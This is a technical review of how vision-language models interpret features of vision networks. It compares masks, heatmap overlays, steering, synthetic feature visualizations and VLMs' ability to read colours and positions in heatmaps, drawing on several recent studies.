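| Gemma 3, later layer | 0.194 | 0.186 | 0.782 | 0.857 |
| InternVL3, middle layer | 0.224 | 0.201 | 0.768 | 0.775 |

Overlays have the higher AUROC and the lower IoU every time, though the AUROC gap for InternVL3 is tiny. These gaps are hard to judge from the raw values because a worthless description doesn't score zero. When Ferrando and colleagues had Gemma 3 describe random directions instead of features (by a method explained below), the descriptions got an IoU of 0.149 and an AUROC of 0.439. On the same 1,000 features, top images with masks reached 0.206 and 0.740. Switching from masks to overlays on Gemma 3's middle layer lowers IoU by a little under a quarter of the difference between the random and real descriptions' scores, and raises AUROC by about the same share. The paper's significance tests compare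 ways of producing descriptions, not masks with overlays.

The two scores probably disagree because a description that focuses on the wrong object can still get a high AUROC if the scene is right. Suppose a feature responds to branches and the explainer writes "a bird perched on a branch". Stable Diffusion will draw a branch along with the bird, the feature will respond to the branch, and the AUROC will be high. But the segmentation model may well mark the bird, and then the IoU will be poor. IoU also favours masks by construction, since a mask shows the explainer the kind of region that the score treats as correct.

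Overlays show where the activation is strongest, which these masks, like MAIA's, do not, and this advantage could raise AUROC. The results don't separate this effect from the effect of tolerating wrong objects.

### The pull of the salient object

Ferrando and colleagues inspected features whose top images had led to poor descriptions and found that the explainer had named the wrong objects. For one feature, it had described a bird on a branch among blossoms, when the feature seemed to respond to the branches. In this error, which they call *contextual bias*, the explainer names a prominent thing that keeps appearing in the top images, usually an animal, although the marked region is the background behind it.

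To measure the bias, the researchers took the 300 features on which their alternative method, steering, beat the top images by the widest margin in IoU. Gemma 3 27B sorted every description into background, animal or other, and the researchers counted the features that were described as background using steering but as an animal using the top images. On Gemma 3, this happened for 7.7% of the features when the top images were masked and 47.7% when they had heatmap overlays. On InternVL3, the figures were 6.3% and 41.7%.

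The table has a misprint in Gemma 3's row, which lists a count of 125 next to 47.7%. A count of 125 out of 300 is 41.7%, and 47.7% would be 143. InternVL3's row also lists 125, with the matching 41.7%, so someone may have copied the count from one row to the other. Whichever percentage is correct for Gemma 3, the error rate with overlays is more than five times the rate with masks.

These percentages don't measure how often the error occurs among features in general. The researchers picked the 300 features, out of roughly 7,700 live ones in Gemma 3's middle-layer SAE, because the top images had done badly on them. The cases they found with overlays make up less than 2% of the live features, and nobody counted cases outside the 300. The test also treats steering's description as correct, so steering's error rate is zero by definition. Gemma 3 27B did the sorting, with no reported human check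 of its categories.

Still, the gap between the formats is large. Masks may help because a VLM interprets a masked image more accurately than a tinted one, in which case a better-drawn overlay could fix the problem. Or they may help only because they hide the bird, which keeps the explainer from naming it. In that case, any format that keeps the whole photograph visible will carry some risk, including MAIA's masks, which only darken the surroundings.

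A direct test would be to erase the bird from the photograph and lay the same green overlay over what remains. If the errors disappeared, that would suggest the visible bird had caused them. Ferrando and colleagues didn't try this. Their choice of colour also complicates the comparison, because background features often lie on leaves and grass, where a green tint is hard to see. Repeating the overlays in magenta would be an easy way to measure how much of the 47.7% comes from the tint.

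I would bet on hiding as the larger cause.

 

Despite the explicit instruction in the overlay prompt, the explainer named an animal in close to half of these cases. Gemma 3 27B also seems prone to naming birds. Shown a plain white image with nothing highlighted, it described a stylized bird in flight, while the 4B and 12B versions correctly reported a blank. This tendency could account for some of the 7.7% that remains with masks, as could stray patches showing parts of a bird, because any activation above zero keeps a patch visible.

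But masks can hide context that an agent needs. To find out whether the classifier relied on the golden retriever or on the tennis ball, the agent has to know that the photograph contains both. If a mask leaves only the ball visible, the agent can correctly conclude that the classifier relied on the ball, but it can't tell what the classifier ignored. Sending the original photograph with the mask fixes this, but it requires a second image and shows the agent the dog again.

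### Steering, which needs no picture of the result

Steering avoids the choice of format. The explainer gets a white image, and while its vision encoder processes the image, the researchers add the feature to the encoder's internal vectors:

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha\, d_i$$

Here $h_j$ is the vector at position $j$ in the layer on which they trained the SAE, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $\alpha$ is a strength they chose on 500 validation features. They make the same change at every position. The language model must then describe the highlighted element in an image that contains only the injected feature. The method needs no image collection and no map, either drawn or written out as text, and it uses one image per feature instead of five.

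On Gemma 3's middle layer, steering matched top images with masks on IoU (both 0.211) but had a lower AUROC (0.675 against 0.723). On the later layer, it also came close on AUROC (0.773 against 0.782). The random directions scored far worse when put through the same procedure, so the descriptions depend on the feature and not on the prompt alone. Descriptions improved as the language model grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters.

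Injecting the feature while showing the explainer the top images gave the best results, raising AUROC on the middle layer to 0.788 with masks and 0.838 with overlays. It helped much less with the misnamed animals. Among the 300 selected features, the rate with overlays fell only from 47.7% to 38.6%, compared with 7.7% for masks without steering, which hide the animal from the explainer.

Steering works only if the feature belongs to the explainer's own vision encoder and the researcher can change that encoder's activations, which developers of commercial models don't allow through their public interfaces. An agent built on Claude can't steer itself with a neuron from ResNet-152. If the subject is Gemma 3's encoder, the agent could call Gemma 3 as a tool and get the result as a sentence. An attribution map can't be used for steering because it is a grid of scores and has no direction to inject.

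Steering can help check descriptions made from images. Ferrando and colleagues found that the more closely a feature's steering-based and image-based descriptions agreed, the better the image-based description scored on AUROC and activation. An agent with thousands of descriptions could use disagreement between the two methods to decide which features to re-examine.

### Overlays against unmarked images

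The only direct comparison with unmarked images is a brief one in an appendix to *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*. GPT-4o-mini received up to five samples that strongly activated a feature, each an image with its question, and completed the sentence "this neuron activates for ...". One version of the pipeline used the plain samples and another added heatmaps. To score a description, a model sorted held-out samples into those that matched it and those that didn't. The paper reports that overlays raised F1 by about 0.2, but it gives no table or number of features. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) had already reported the same gain for the same pipeline in February. The two teams overlap, so the papers should be counted as reporting one early result.

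A gain of 0.2 would be large, but the scoring is flawed because the model that checked the descriptions also saw the overlays. If the heatmaps are concentrated in one spot on samples that activate the feature and scattered on random ones, the checking model could sort the samples by how the heatmaps look, and F1 would rise even if the descriptions were no better. Using overlays to write the descriptions and plain images to check them would remove the problem.

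These overlays also differ from Ferrando's because they show the attention of the heads that contribute most to the feature, rather than the feature's own activation. An attention map shows which parts of the image a head drew on, so it is closer to an attribution map than an activation map is. The result is therefore relevant to attribution maps, but too weak to support firm conclusions about them.

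### Overlays, outlines and sentences

*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) used a test that avoids this flaw. GPT-5.6-Terra, a much newer model than the explainers above, saw evidence about a feature and then had to pick which of two unmarked test images activated it more. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The pairs were deliberately hard, because the vision encoder's overall representations of the two images were very similar, but one image activated the feature more than six times as strongly as the other.

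In one experiment, Gu and colleagues varied how the top images were marked, using 200 features of DINOv3, a vision encoder, on photographs of birds. GPT-5.6-Terra chose correctly in 67.0% of 1,000 pairs with coloured outlines around the active patches, and in 70.6% with a red-to-blue overlay. Neither format hides anything, so this difference must come from how well the model can use the marks. Gu and colleagues suggest that the overlay separates strong from weak activation more clearly, especially when many patches are active. The 3.6-point gap shrank to 1.6 points when the model had further evidence about the feature.

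Gu and colleagues' result supports overlays for features that lie on the main object, but it doesn't apply to other features or rebut the case for masks. They didn't test masks, and they excluded every feature with more than 20% of its activation on the background. Those are the features for which Ferrando's explainers named the bird. They also supplied each original photograph next to its overlay, so the model could still see any detail that the tint covered.

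They also compared pictures with text. GPT-5.6-Terra wrote a one-sentence description from the evidence, then made its choices from that sentence alone. The table shows accuracy on 200 bird features. "Bottom images" are images on which the feature is least active, and "reconstructions" are versions of the top images that show the effect of weakening or strengthening the feature.

| Evidence | Sentence only | Images |
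|---|---|---|
| Top images | 62.9% | 63.4% |
| Top images and reconstructions | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Top and bottom images | 67.3% | 69.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 72.9% |

Images outperformed text in every comparison, and the gap widened as the evidence grew. Gu and colleagues point out that a single sentence can hold only so much information. But because the text here only summarizes the images, the comparison doesn't show how a model would do with the full map written out as numbers. The model can also take a shortcut with images by matching a test photograph to a similar-looking exemplar without working out what the feature is.

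Scores also depend on which features are sampled. Top images with overlays scored 70.6% in the comparison with outlines but 63.4% here, although both experiments used 200 features from the same encoder and dataset. A difference of a few points between formats means little unless the formats were tested on the same features, as they were within each experiment.

Adding bottom images for contrast helped most. In the main experiment, with 1,000 features per setting, it raised accuracy on birds with DINOv3 from 66.3% to 73.0%, a bigger gain than from replacing outlines with overlays. The published prompt for this condition mentions a top image and a bottom image but no overlay, while according to the main text, overlays accompany the top images. If the prompt is right, accuracy was higher with unmarked top and bottom images than with marked top images alone.

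A contrast also helps identify which property of a marked region a feature responds to. A bird's tail may be white, spread and in flight all at once, and even a perfect map of the tail doesn't reveal which of these matters. The reconstructions are meant to show this. In one example, strengthening a feature made the tail whiter without changing its pose. Adding reconstructions to the top images gained 1.9 points on birds with DINOv3 but lost 3.3 points on ImageNet, so they don't reliably improve results.

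Gu and colleagues also give a reason for caution about IoU. On their bird features, the descriptions' IoU stayed between 0.232 and 0.248 whatever evidence the explainer had, even though the choice test separated the descriptions by several points. That spread of 0.016 is slightly wider than the 0.013 gap between masks and overlays on Gemma 3's middle layer. Ferrando's IoU values are probably more informative than these, because segmentation models handle ordinary ImageNet objects better than fine details of plumage. But the count of misnamed animals is stronger evidence for masks than the IoU averages are.

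### Painted activations in a diffusion model

Many teams choose a format without comparing it with another. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) studied FLUX.1, an image generator with 12 billion parameters. They overlaid each feature's activations in blue on the generated images and gave the images to Gemini 2.0 Flash. They told it to write down which parts of each image were highlighted before naming the common pattern. Under Ferrando's prompts, the explainer writes the final sentence straight away. Having it state the location first might make it less likely to be distracted by a salient object, and this would be easy to test.

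Gemini 2.0 Flash was also the judge. It received a description and an image with the activations painted in blue, and scored the description's accuracy from 0 to 1. The judge therefore depended on the same markings as the explainer, so if the model misread blue paint over a blue sky, it could make the same mistake in both roles.

Shabalin and colleagues report no check of these scores against human ratings. Features from an SAE and from ITDA, a method that builds its directions from individual training examples, scored about equally well. But when the researchers looked through the features themselves, they saw that the SAE features tended to capture objects such as hats and faces, while the ITDA features captured colours, textures and regions. They also warn that the pipeline may be biased towards simple properties such as colour, and leave that question to future work.

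### A VLM that grades heatmaps from 0 to 5

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025) compared their pipeline with human judgement in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*. Their VLM receives a classifier's predicted label and an attribution map from Grad-CAM, a standard method for image classifiers. It writes a short evaluation and grades the classifier's attention from 0 (unrelated to the object) to 5 (on the whole object and nothing else). This task is close to what an agent has to decide about the retriever and the ball.

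They preferred masks to overlays on the grounds that a heatmap's colours can cover the details by which a VLM recognizes an object. Since an attribution map has no natural cutoff, they used a soft one. Each pixel's brightness is multiplied by

$$M = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\alpha(\beta - v)}}$$

where $v$ is the map's value at that pixel, between 0 and 1, $\beta$ is the threshold and $\alpha$ sets how sharp the edge is. With their main setting of $\alpha = 25$ and $\beta = 0.4$, a pixel with a value of 0.5 keeps 92% of its brightness and a pixel with a value of 0.3 keeps 8%.

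For the human comparison, the authors graded 200 images and averaged their grades. They then judged whether each text the VLMs wrote was acceptable.

| VLM and format | Correlation with human grades | Acceptable texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, masks | 0.54 | 85.58% |
| GPT-4o-mini, overlays | 0.53 | 75.62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, masks | 0.50 | 79.41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, overlays | 0.41 | 54.22% |

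The human graders correlated with one another at 0.71 on average, so the VLMs agreed with them much less than they agreed with one another. Both models wrote clearly better texts when given masks. In grading, the format mattered for Gemini 1.5 Flash but hardly at all for GPT-4o-mini. Both are small models from 2024. The people who judged the texts had designed the pipeline. The two formats came with differently worded prompts and grading scales, so some of the gap may be due to the wording.

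The threshold mattered more than the format. With $\beta = 0.6$, which hides more of the image, Gemini's correlation with the human grades rose from 0.50 to 0.64. Nguyen and colleagues tried only three settings and compared them on the same images, so 0.64 is probably slightly too high. But a tool builder who switches from overlays to masks and picks a poor threshold could lose much of the benefit.

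This study also can't tell whether masks help the VLM read the map or just hide the rest of the image. When a classifier has relied on the lawn, a mask hides the dog, so the VLM can't give credit for it. An overlay keeps the dog visible, which may lead the VLM to grade generously. Masks also make part of the grading scale hard to apply, because the VLM has to judge how much of the object the map covers while the rest of the object is black.

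In a final experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained 31 classifiers to tell cats from dogs, some on data in which every cat picture had a red dot in the top right corner. They graded 20 images per classifier. Normal classifiers predicted correctly but received a low grade on 28.7% of images, compared with 47.1% for classifiers trained with the dot. Grades across a batch of images can therefore help identify a suspicious classifier, but a low grade on a single image is weak evidence, because normal classifiers also received one on more than a quarter of their images.

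## Synthetic feature visualizations as input to a model

The bird that misled Ferrando's explainers was in the exemplars because birds often perch on branches. A feature visualization should avoid this problem because software generates it from scratch to activate a single feature, and adding a bird would not help. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) gives this as a main reason for making one, because optimization separates what causes a response from what merely appears alongside the cause. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) adds that the method needs only the subject model, so it works when the training images are unavailable.

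### From noise to a picture

Erhan and colleagues introduced the method, called *activation maximization*, in 2009. Olah and colleagues developed the version that later researchers tested on people. The software starts with an image $x$ of random noise, runs it through the subject model and reads the feature's activation $a(x)$. It then computes the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the activation, and takes a small step in that direction:

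$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, \nabla_x a(x)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Without further constraints, thousands of such steps produce fine, noisy patterns that activate the feature strongly and look meaningless to a person. Olah and colleagues think these patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a network. To get a legible picture, researchers change the objective:

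$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[a(\tau(x))\big] - \lambda R(x)$$

The transformation $\tau$ randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image a little before each step, so a pattern that works only at one exact position has no advantage. $R$ penalizes unnatural images, such as those with large differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. For most of their pictures, Olah and colleagues used only the transformations, with shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees. They also adjusted the image's frequency components instead of its pixels, which reduced the noise further. They ran 2,560 steps.

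A stronger constraint is to search only among images that a trained image generator can produce. The results look far more like photographs, but it is unclear which parts come from the subject model and which from the generator. The more realistic images are probably easier for a VLM to name, but the name may describe something the generator added.

A single visualization can also show only part of what a feature responds to, so a tool that returns one per feature can hide the rest. One visualization by Olah and colleagues seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. They then generated a set of pictures for the same neuron, adding a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had upward curves. They concluded that the neuron responds mostly to fur texture. Its exemplars supported this, since they included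 a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another neuron's set showed cats, foxes and cars.

### Why text can't replace the picture

Even a small colour image of 224×224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Written as text with separators, these numbers take at least 300,000 tokens, while the image itself takes 64 under Anthropic's rule for counting image tokens.

A list of the picture's pixel values would be hard to interpret as well as long. A pixel's red value means almost nothing by itself, unlike each number in the 24×24 attribution map, which is why the map could go into text. Fur is recognizable only from the relations among hundreds of neighbouring pixels, so shrinking the picture to 24×24 would make the list short enough but remove the fur. An agent with a code tool can compute the average colour or the dominant direction of the lines, which might be enough for a feature that detects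 red or horizontal stripes, but not for one that detects dog fur.

A caption is short, but it replaces the evidence with an interpretation. If a captioning model had seen only the first dog picture, it might well have written "the top of a dog's head", and an agent given only that caption could not have noticed the fur. So for this kind of result, the useful comparison is between a visualization and other pictures.

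### What people learn from visualizations

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared synthetic feature visualizations with photographs. A participant saw nine reference images that strongly activate a feature of the image classifier Inception V1 and nine that activate it least. The reference images were either all photographs or all synthetic images made with Olah and colleagues' method. The participant then picked which of two new photographs strongly activates the feature. Ten people took part in the main experiment and 23 in a second one.

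Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that should favour visualizations if they isolate what causes a feature to activate. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a feature and covered a 90×90-pixel square in each, in one copy where this lowers the activation most and in the other where it lowers it least. Each of the 323 crowdworkers saw nine strongly activating references of one type, or no references, and chose the copy that activates the feature more.

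| Experiment | Synthetic references | Exemplars | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, main experiment | 82% | 92% | near 50% |
| Same task, second experiment | 72% | 91% | not tested |
| Same task, one activating reference only | 64–65% | 73% | not tested |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered squares | 67–68% | 66–67% | 60% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy throughout. Visualizations clearly help people choose between photographs, but exemplars help more and let people answer almost four seconds faster. Experts did no better than lay participants. Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage as references because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the method is meant to explain how a network handles natural images. That is a fair reply for most interpretability work, but visualizations may still be better at revealing unusual inputs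 that no dataset contains.

The results of the covered-squares test, a question about causes, are less favorable to visualizations. Visualizations gave no measurable advantage over exemplars, and a mixture of five exemplars and four visualizations did no better than either alone. Always choosing the version that leaves the most prominent object uncovered, with no references, would have scored 63%.

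Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task of choosing between photographs with nine models, 767 units and more than 1,900 participants. Exemplars helped more than visualizations in every model tested with both. Visualizations worked better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary one, but still not as well as exemplars. They made no visualizations for vision transformers because they found no generally accepted method. Many of the encoders people now want to study, including CLIP's and DINOv3's, are vision transformers.

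A more recent control experiment casts some doubt on the absolute scores. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) took trials from the nine-model study and replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each feature's ranking, which reveal little about the feature. Participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could apparently use the least activating images to rule out one candidate. If those images all show corn, for example, the photograph of corn is probably the wrong choice. Part of Borowski's 82% may therefore come from elimination. Exemplars also did better in the comparison with a single activating reference, which doesn't have this problem. The gain that Gu and colleagues got from adding bottom images may also include some elimination by the VLM, although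 their test pairs looked alike, which makes elimination harder.

### Visualizations that misrepresent a unit

All these experiments assume that the visualization accurately shows what the unit does. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that someone who controls the model can make the visualization misleading. They built a small circuit into Inception V1 around a unit that responds to feathers. An added classifier distinguishes natural images from those produced during optimization, with 99.49% accuracy. For natural images, the circuit passes on the unit's response to feathers. During optimization, it passes on the response of a different unit, which detects donuts. The visualization then shows donuts, although the feather unit doesn't respond to donuts in photographs. When Geirhos and colleagues did this to the whole last layer, the network's accuracy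 fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Their other method needs no classifier. Visualizations usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so the method adds units that stay inactive in the range photographs produce and override the original unit's response above it. With these additions, all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 had nearly identical visualizations, but the network's accuracy didn't change.

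A better VLM would not help, because even a perfect one would correctly report that the image shows donuts. An agent with MAIA's tools could catch the deception by running photographs of donuts and feathers through the unit and comparing the activations. This check seems essential when auditing a model that someone else built.

Geirhos and colleagues also found a problem in an ordinary Inception V1 that had not been manipulated. They visualized the output unit for each class and compared how the network processes the visualization with how it processes photographs of the same class. On their similarity scale, 1 means the internal activations are as similar as those of two photographs from the same class, and 0 means they are only as similar as those of photographs from different classes. Similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last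 third. The network thus processes a visualization of its cat unit differently from a photograph of a cat through most of its layers, even though both get a high "cat" score. They tested only last-layer units, so the result is weaker evidence about features in the middle of a network.

They also proved a limit on what any reader can infer. Suppose a reader knows the images that give a unit its highest and lowest activation, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$, along with those two values. By always guessing the midpoint, the reader is never wrong by more than

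$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

For neural networks in general, no rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for any rule there is a network with the same two images and values on which its error is at least this large. This worst-case result is consistent with the human scores, which show that visualizations of real networks usually carry some information, but it means that a reader can't rely on the visualization alone. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses, always together with dataset images, and advise against using them to confirm anything.

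### VLMs as readers

A brief search found no experiment in which a VLM describes feature visualizations or matches them to photographs. The nearest case is *One-Step is Enough* (2024), which used GPT-4o to caption SAE features in an image generator. GPT-4o saw five unrelated images, then a row of nine in which the feature's activation rose from about 10% to 90% of its maximum, and then the images that activated it most. It also saw masked versions with the inactive regions painted white. A generator produced all the activating images, but the researchers selected them for their activation rather than optimizing them, so they are closer to exemplars than to visualizations. The reconstructions that Gu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Terra, with mixed results, are somewhat closer to visualizations.

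It is hard to predict how well a VLM would interpret feature visualizations. Gemma 3 27B reported a bird in a blank white image, which suggests that some VLMs will name an object in any colourful pattern. But pictures of every GoogLeNet (Inception V1) channel have been public since 2017, and a VLM might recognize some of them from training. A test should therefore use a newer subject model.

Researchers could easily reuse the human experiments by giving a VLM the same trials. Zimmermann and colleagues released their 130,000 responses to help others develop automated measures. But success at matching wouldn't prove that the VLM had understood the feature. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) gave the task to LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity that produces no words, and LPIPS's choices agreed with people's on the early layers of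 ResNet-50. A VLM's score would therefore mean little unless it was higher than LPIPS's.

### Asking a VLM where a feature fires and what it represents

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that participants can't solve by elimination. They trained SAEs on six vision transformers and, for each feature, showed participants a visualization, nine exemplars, and a heatmap for each exemplar. They made the visualizations with MACO, a 2023 method for deeper networks. In the *localizability* task, the participant clicks on the place in a new photograph where the feature should fire. In the *semanticity* task, the participant writes a short description of the feature and rates their confidence in it. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

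A click's score depends on the new photograph's heatmap. Let $p$ be the share of pixels whose value is no higher than the value at the click, and $p_\mu$ the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\, p / p_\mu & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\ 0.5 + 0.5\,(p - p_\mu)/(1 - p_\mu) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the mean lies at the 70th percentile, a click at the 94th scores 0.90 and a click at the 35th scores 0.25. Median scores ranged from 0.71 for DINOv2 to 0.86 for ViT-B, a transformer trained on labelled images.

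A VLM can do this task by returning a pair of coordinates, which the same formula can score. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but uniformly random clicks average $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, or 0.40 in this example. A study with VLMs should therefore score random clicks on the same photographs. It should also score clicks on the most prominent object, since a VLM is likely to point there when it doesn't understand the feature. A VLM might also understand the feature but point inaccurately. Asking it to point at named objects in the same photographs would show how much of the error comes from pointing.

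To score descriptions, Colin and colleagues cut a 96×96-pixel crop around the strongest activation in each exemplar and used CLIP to measure how well the text fits the crops. The six models' medians lay between 0.253 and 0.274, compared with an average of 0.19 for unrelated pairs. They also measured how closely different people's descriptions of a feature agree. Using this agreement score with VLMs would require several different VLMs, because repeated runs of one can all make the same mistake. CLIP may also give higher scores to text that reads like a caption, which VLMs write fluently, so it would be safer to compare formats within one VLM than to compare VLMs with people. It would also be safer to add an AUROC test like Ferrando's. Stated confidence can't replace either score, because people were most confident about DINOv2's features but did worst at pointing on them.

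Colin and colleagues' participants always saw all three kinds of evidence, so the results can't show what the visualization contributed. One could test a VLM on every feature with the visualization alone, with exemplars alone, with exemplars and heatmaps, and with all three. Two further conditions could replace the visualization with a caption written by a fresh copy of the VLM, or with the visualization of a different feature. If showing a different feature's visualization didn't lower the scores, the VLM wasn't using the picture. Writing the heatmaps out as grids of numbers would extend the experiment to activation maps. With 20 images of 224×224 pixels per trial, showing a VLM all the evidence for the 1,677 localizability trials that Colin and colleagues ran on each model would cost under $10 in image tokens at Claude Opus 5.5's listed price.

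## Reading colour and position from a heatmap

To work out how much the tennis ball contributed, an agent reading the golden retriever's attribution map as a heatmap has to find the ball's cells, judge their colour, match that colour to the colour bar and report the result as a value or a place. With a grid of numbers, it can skip the two colour steps. An error at any step can put the same wrong sentence in the agent's notes, so an overall score for heatmap reading is little help in improving the heatmap. Most of the evidence on the individual steps comes from other kinds of picture.

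### The ends of the colour bar

Thermal photographs closely resemble interpretability heatmaps. The camera measures a temperature at every pixel, software turns the temperatures into colours, and a colour bar at the edge gives the scale. In *ThermEval*, Shrivastava, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on about 55,000 questions about thermal images. For the temperature questions, they took over a thousand photographs of 35 people with a camera that records a 256×192 grid of temperatures, so they knew the correct value at every pixel.

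Most of the models could read the ends of the colour bar, though this step involves only two printed numbers and no colour. The two larger InternVL3 models, both Qwen2.5-VL models and several others gave the minimum and maximum with no measurable error, as people did. The failures were mostly in reading print. The smallest InternVL3 model in the test sometimes missed a decimal point and read 33.5 as 335, and MiniCPM-V 2.6 sometimes added 200 to the true value.

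### From a colour to a value

Shrivastava and colleagues asked for the temperature at a point in the image marked with a ring and an arrow, at a pair of coordinates (with axes drawn on the image), and of a body part. They also asked which of two people had the hotter forehead, nose or chest, and how one person's three body parts ranked by temperature. The table gives average errors in degrees Celsius and the share of correct comparisons.

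| Reader | Marked point | Coordinates | Body part | Two people | Order of three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 38B | 3.63 | 2.97 | 1.51 | 48% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (smaller model) | 2.88 | 3.21 | 2.14 | 44% | 32% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 1.55 | 1.58 | 1.03 | 58% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.86 | 1.94 | 1.47 | 74% | 61% |
| People | 2.73 | not reported | 2.04 | 84% | 54% |
| Random guessing | not reported | not reported | not reported | 50% | 17% |

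An error of three degrees is hard to judge without knowing how much the temperatures vary, and the paper gives no score for a constant guess. The results of BLIP-2, an older model, allow a rough estimate of that score. Its answers at marked points were 31.34 degrees too low on average, and its average absolute error was the same size, so it probably answered close to zero nearly every time. In that case, the standard deviation of its errors, 3.35 degrees, is also roughly the standard deviation of the true temperatures. Always answering with the average temperature would then give a root mean square error (which weights large errors more) of about 3.35 degrees.

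No open model beat the constant guess without fine-tuning. The best had a root mean square error of 3.84 at marked points, compared with 3.00 for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.77 for Gemini 3 Pro. If the estimate is right, the open models could read both ends of the colour bar, but there is no evidence that they used the colours in between, and the Gemini 3 models used them only moderately well. People may not have beaten the constant guess either. Their average error was about 2.7 degrees, the same as the error expected from a constant guess if the temperatures were normally distributed.

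MiniCPM-V 2.6 and the smallest InternVL3 sometimes answered from expectation, giving 37 °C for a body part regardless of the image. Errors were generally lowest for body parts, perhaps because a model that knows roughly how warm skin is can estimate the temperature with little information from the image. An explainer reading an attribution map would also be answering from expectation if it reported that the classifier relied on the dog because classifiers usually do. The explainers that named salient objects when shown overlays came close to this mistake.

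Five models scored exactly 39% on the 155 two-person questions, although comparing two regions ought to be easier because the reader only has to decide which colour is hotter. They would have got the same score by always choosing the same side. Always choosing the other side would score 61%, exactly what Llama 3.2, the best open model, scored. Only Gemini 3 Pro and people did better. People got only 54% right on the ordering task, so many of the differences were probably too small to see, which makes that task less informative about heatmaps.

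### Colour maps, prompts and fine-tuning

Shrivastava and colleagues also redrew thermal images in five colour maps: grey, magma, viridis, spring and summer, but they asked the models only whether each picture was a thermal image or an ordinary photograph. InternVL3 38B was always right. LLaVA-1.5 recognized 77% of one dataset's images in magma but under 1% in summer, which runs from green to yellow. Phi-3 did worst in grey, recognizing 26% of another dataset's images, compared with 98% in magma.

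Magma and viridis seem the safest choices. Most models recognized them, and both get steadily lighter from low values to high, so a reader that confuses two hues can still use the lightness. The recognition results don't show which colour map is best for reading values, though, because a model can recognize a picture as thermal and still misread every value in it.

Longer prompts explaining how colours encode temperature made some models much better at recognizing thermal images, but their effect on temperature estimates was small and often harmful. Qwen2.5-VL's error fell from 4.75 to 4.46 degrees at marked points but rose from 3.65 to 4.22 with coordinates. In the main results, what appears to be the same model had errors of 2.88 and 3.21 degrees with the plain prompt. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so gaps of about one degree between models deserve little weight.

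Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Shrivastava and colleagues trained a small set of added weights in Qwen2.5-VL, splitting the questions into three parts so that they could test the model on every question. Its errors fell by about half. Gemini 3 Pro was still ahead on both kinds of comparison, although they conclude that the fine-tuned model beats every other model they evaluated. Some of the gain may come from the model remembering images it saw in training, since they don't mention keeping all questions about one image in the same part. Even so, the size of the improvement suggests that the model's earlier errors came more from a lack of practice with this kind of picture than from an inability to see the colours.

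*ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 VLMs on colour judgement without a scale, using multiple-choice questions. The best model at comparing colours (GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step) scored 71.3%, against 79.8% for people. The best model at estimating how much of an image a colour covers scored 58.0%, against 59.6% for people. These models are several generations old, and an agent with a code tool can compute a colour's coverage from the array instead of estimating it by eye.

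### Reporting the place

A VLM can locate an object correctly and still report the wrong position. In *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision–Language Models*, Frontera Del Valle (2026) showed models 200 photographs from COCO, a standard dataset, and asked which of nine equal areas contained a named object. The answer was always a number from 1 to 9. Only the descriptions of the options varied, which were either English names such as "top-left", the pixel coordinates of each area's centre, or coordinates rescaled to run from 0 to 999. Random guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time.

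| Model | English names | Pixel coordinates | 0–999 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 68.5% | 20.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| InternVL3-2B | 46.0% | 13.5% | 19.0% |
| Gemini (September 2026) | 94.5% | 79.0% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4o | 39.0% | 34.0% | 22.0% |

The 20.0% score understates how well Qwen3-VL-4B can locate objects. Its vision was good enough for 68.5%, and the rest of the loss came from the way the options were written. The two Qwen models tied when the options were in English, but each scored far higher than the other in the coordinate system its developers used for training. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored below chance on the 0–999 scale because it often read those numbers as pixels. In 53% of trials, it chose the option that would have been nearest to the object if the numbers were pixels.

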